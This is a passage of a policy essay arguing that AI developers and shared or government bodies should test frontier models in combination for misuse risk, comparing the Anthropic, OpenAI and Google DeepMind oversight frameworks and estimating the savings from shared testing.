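Jones and colleagues want developers to do this work and to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues more generally for holding developers responsible. He writes that the chance of someone using an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them". He also proposes principles for legislation, so he doesn't want to leave everything to the companies.

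Several practical reasons support this view. A developer has the helpful-only version of its model, the records of how customers use it, and the power to change its safeguards or delay its release. Like anyone else, it can download open-weight models to test alongside its own. Sending the helpful-only version to an outside laboratory would give thieves another place to steal it from. A developer might also treat approval by a shared body as permission to stop looking for risks itself.

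Of the three frameworks, Anthropic's has the clearest case for shared oversight. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. In the meantime, independent bodies such as auditors could review the arguments voluntarily. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so one careful company can't contain it alone. The proposal doesn't mention a laboratory for testing combinations of models, but a reviewer could reject a safety argument that ignored the other models a system is likely to work with.

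OpenAI keeps more of the decision inside the company. An internal safety group makes recommendations and leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. When OpenAI judges that a release needs deeper testing, it uses outside evaluators if suitable ones are available. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", but it agrees with Anthropic that some safeguards help society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

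The case for a shared body is strongest when both models are closed. In the attacks on Mexican government agencies, the hacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Anthropic could have tested its model with the public version of GPT-4.1, but it didn't have OpenAI's helpful-only version or OpenAI's logs. OpenAI had the same problem with Anthropic's model. A body trusted by both companies could test the two models together, with and without refusals, and compare the companies' logs.

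Shared testing would also save some money. In the example of the criminal group, a developer tests 11 setups at $5,000 each. Six involve only the three partner models, alone or with copies of themselves, and would be the same for every developer. If ten developers each ran the full test, they would spend $550,000 in total. If a shared body ran the six common setups once, then the other five for each developer, the total would be $280,000. That saving is small for such companies. The more important benefit is that all ten results would use the same tasks, harness and baselines, so differences between models would not be due to different testing methods.

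Government institutes could do this work most easily, since AISI and CAISI already test models from several developers. They could also repeat tests when a new open-weight model appears, and include older open-weight models whose developers have little reason to pay for more testing. The main obstacle is access. Without legal power to demand helpful-only versions, an institute can test only what companies agree to share, and a company has little reason to volunteer for a test that might show its model makes a rival's more dangerous.

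Each developer can test its new model with open-weight partners before release, since it needs nobody's permission to use them. A shared body is better placed to test pairs of closed models and to repeat tests after release. Each developer would still have to act on the results, because it controls its own model's safeguards.
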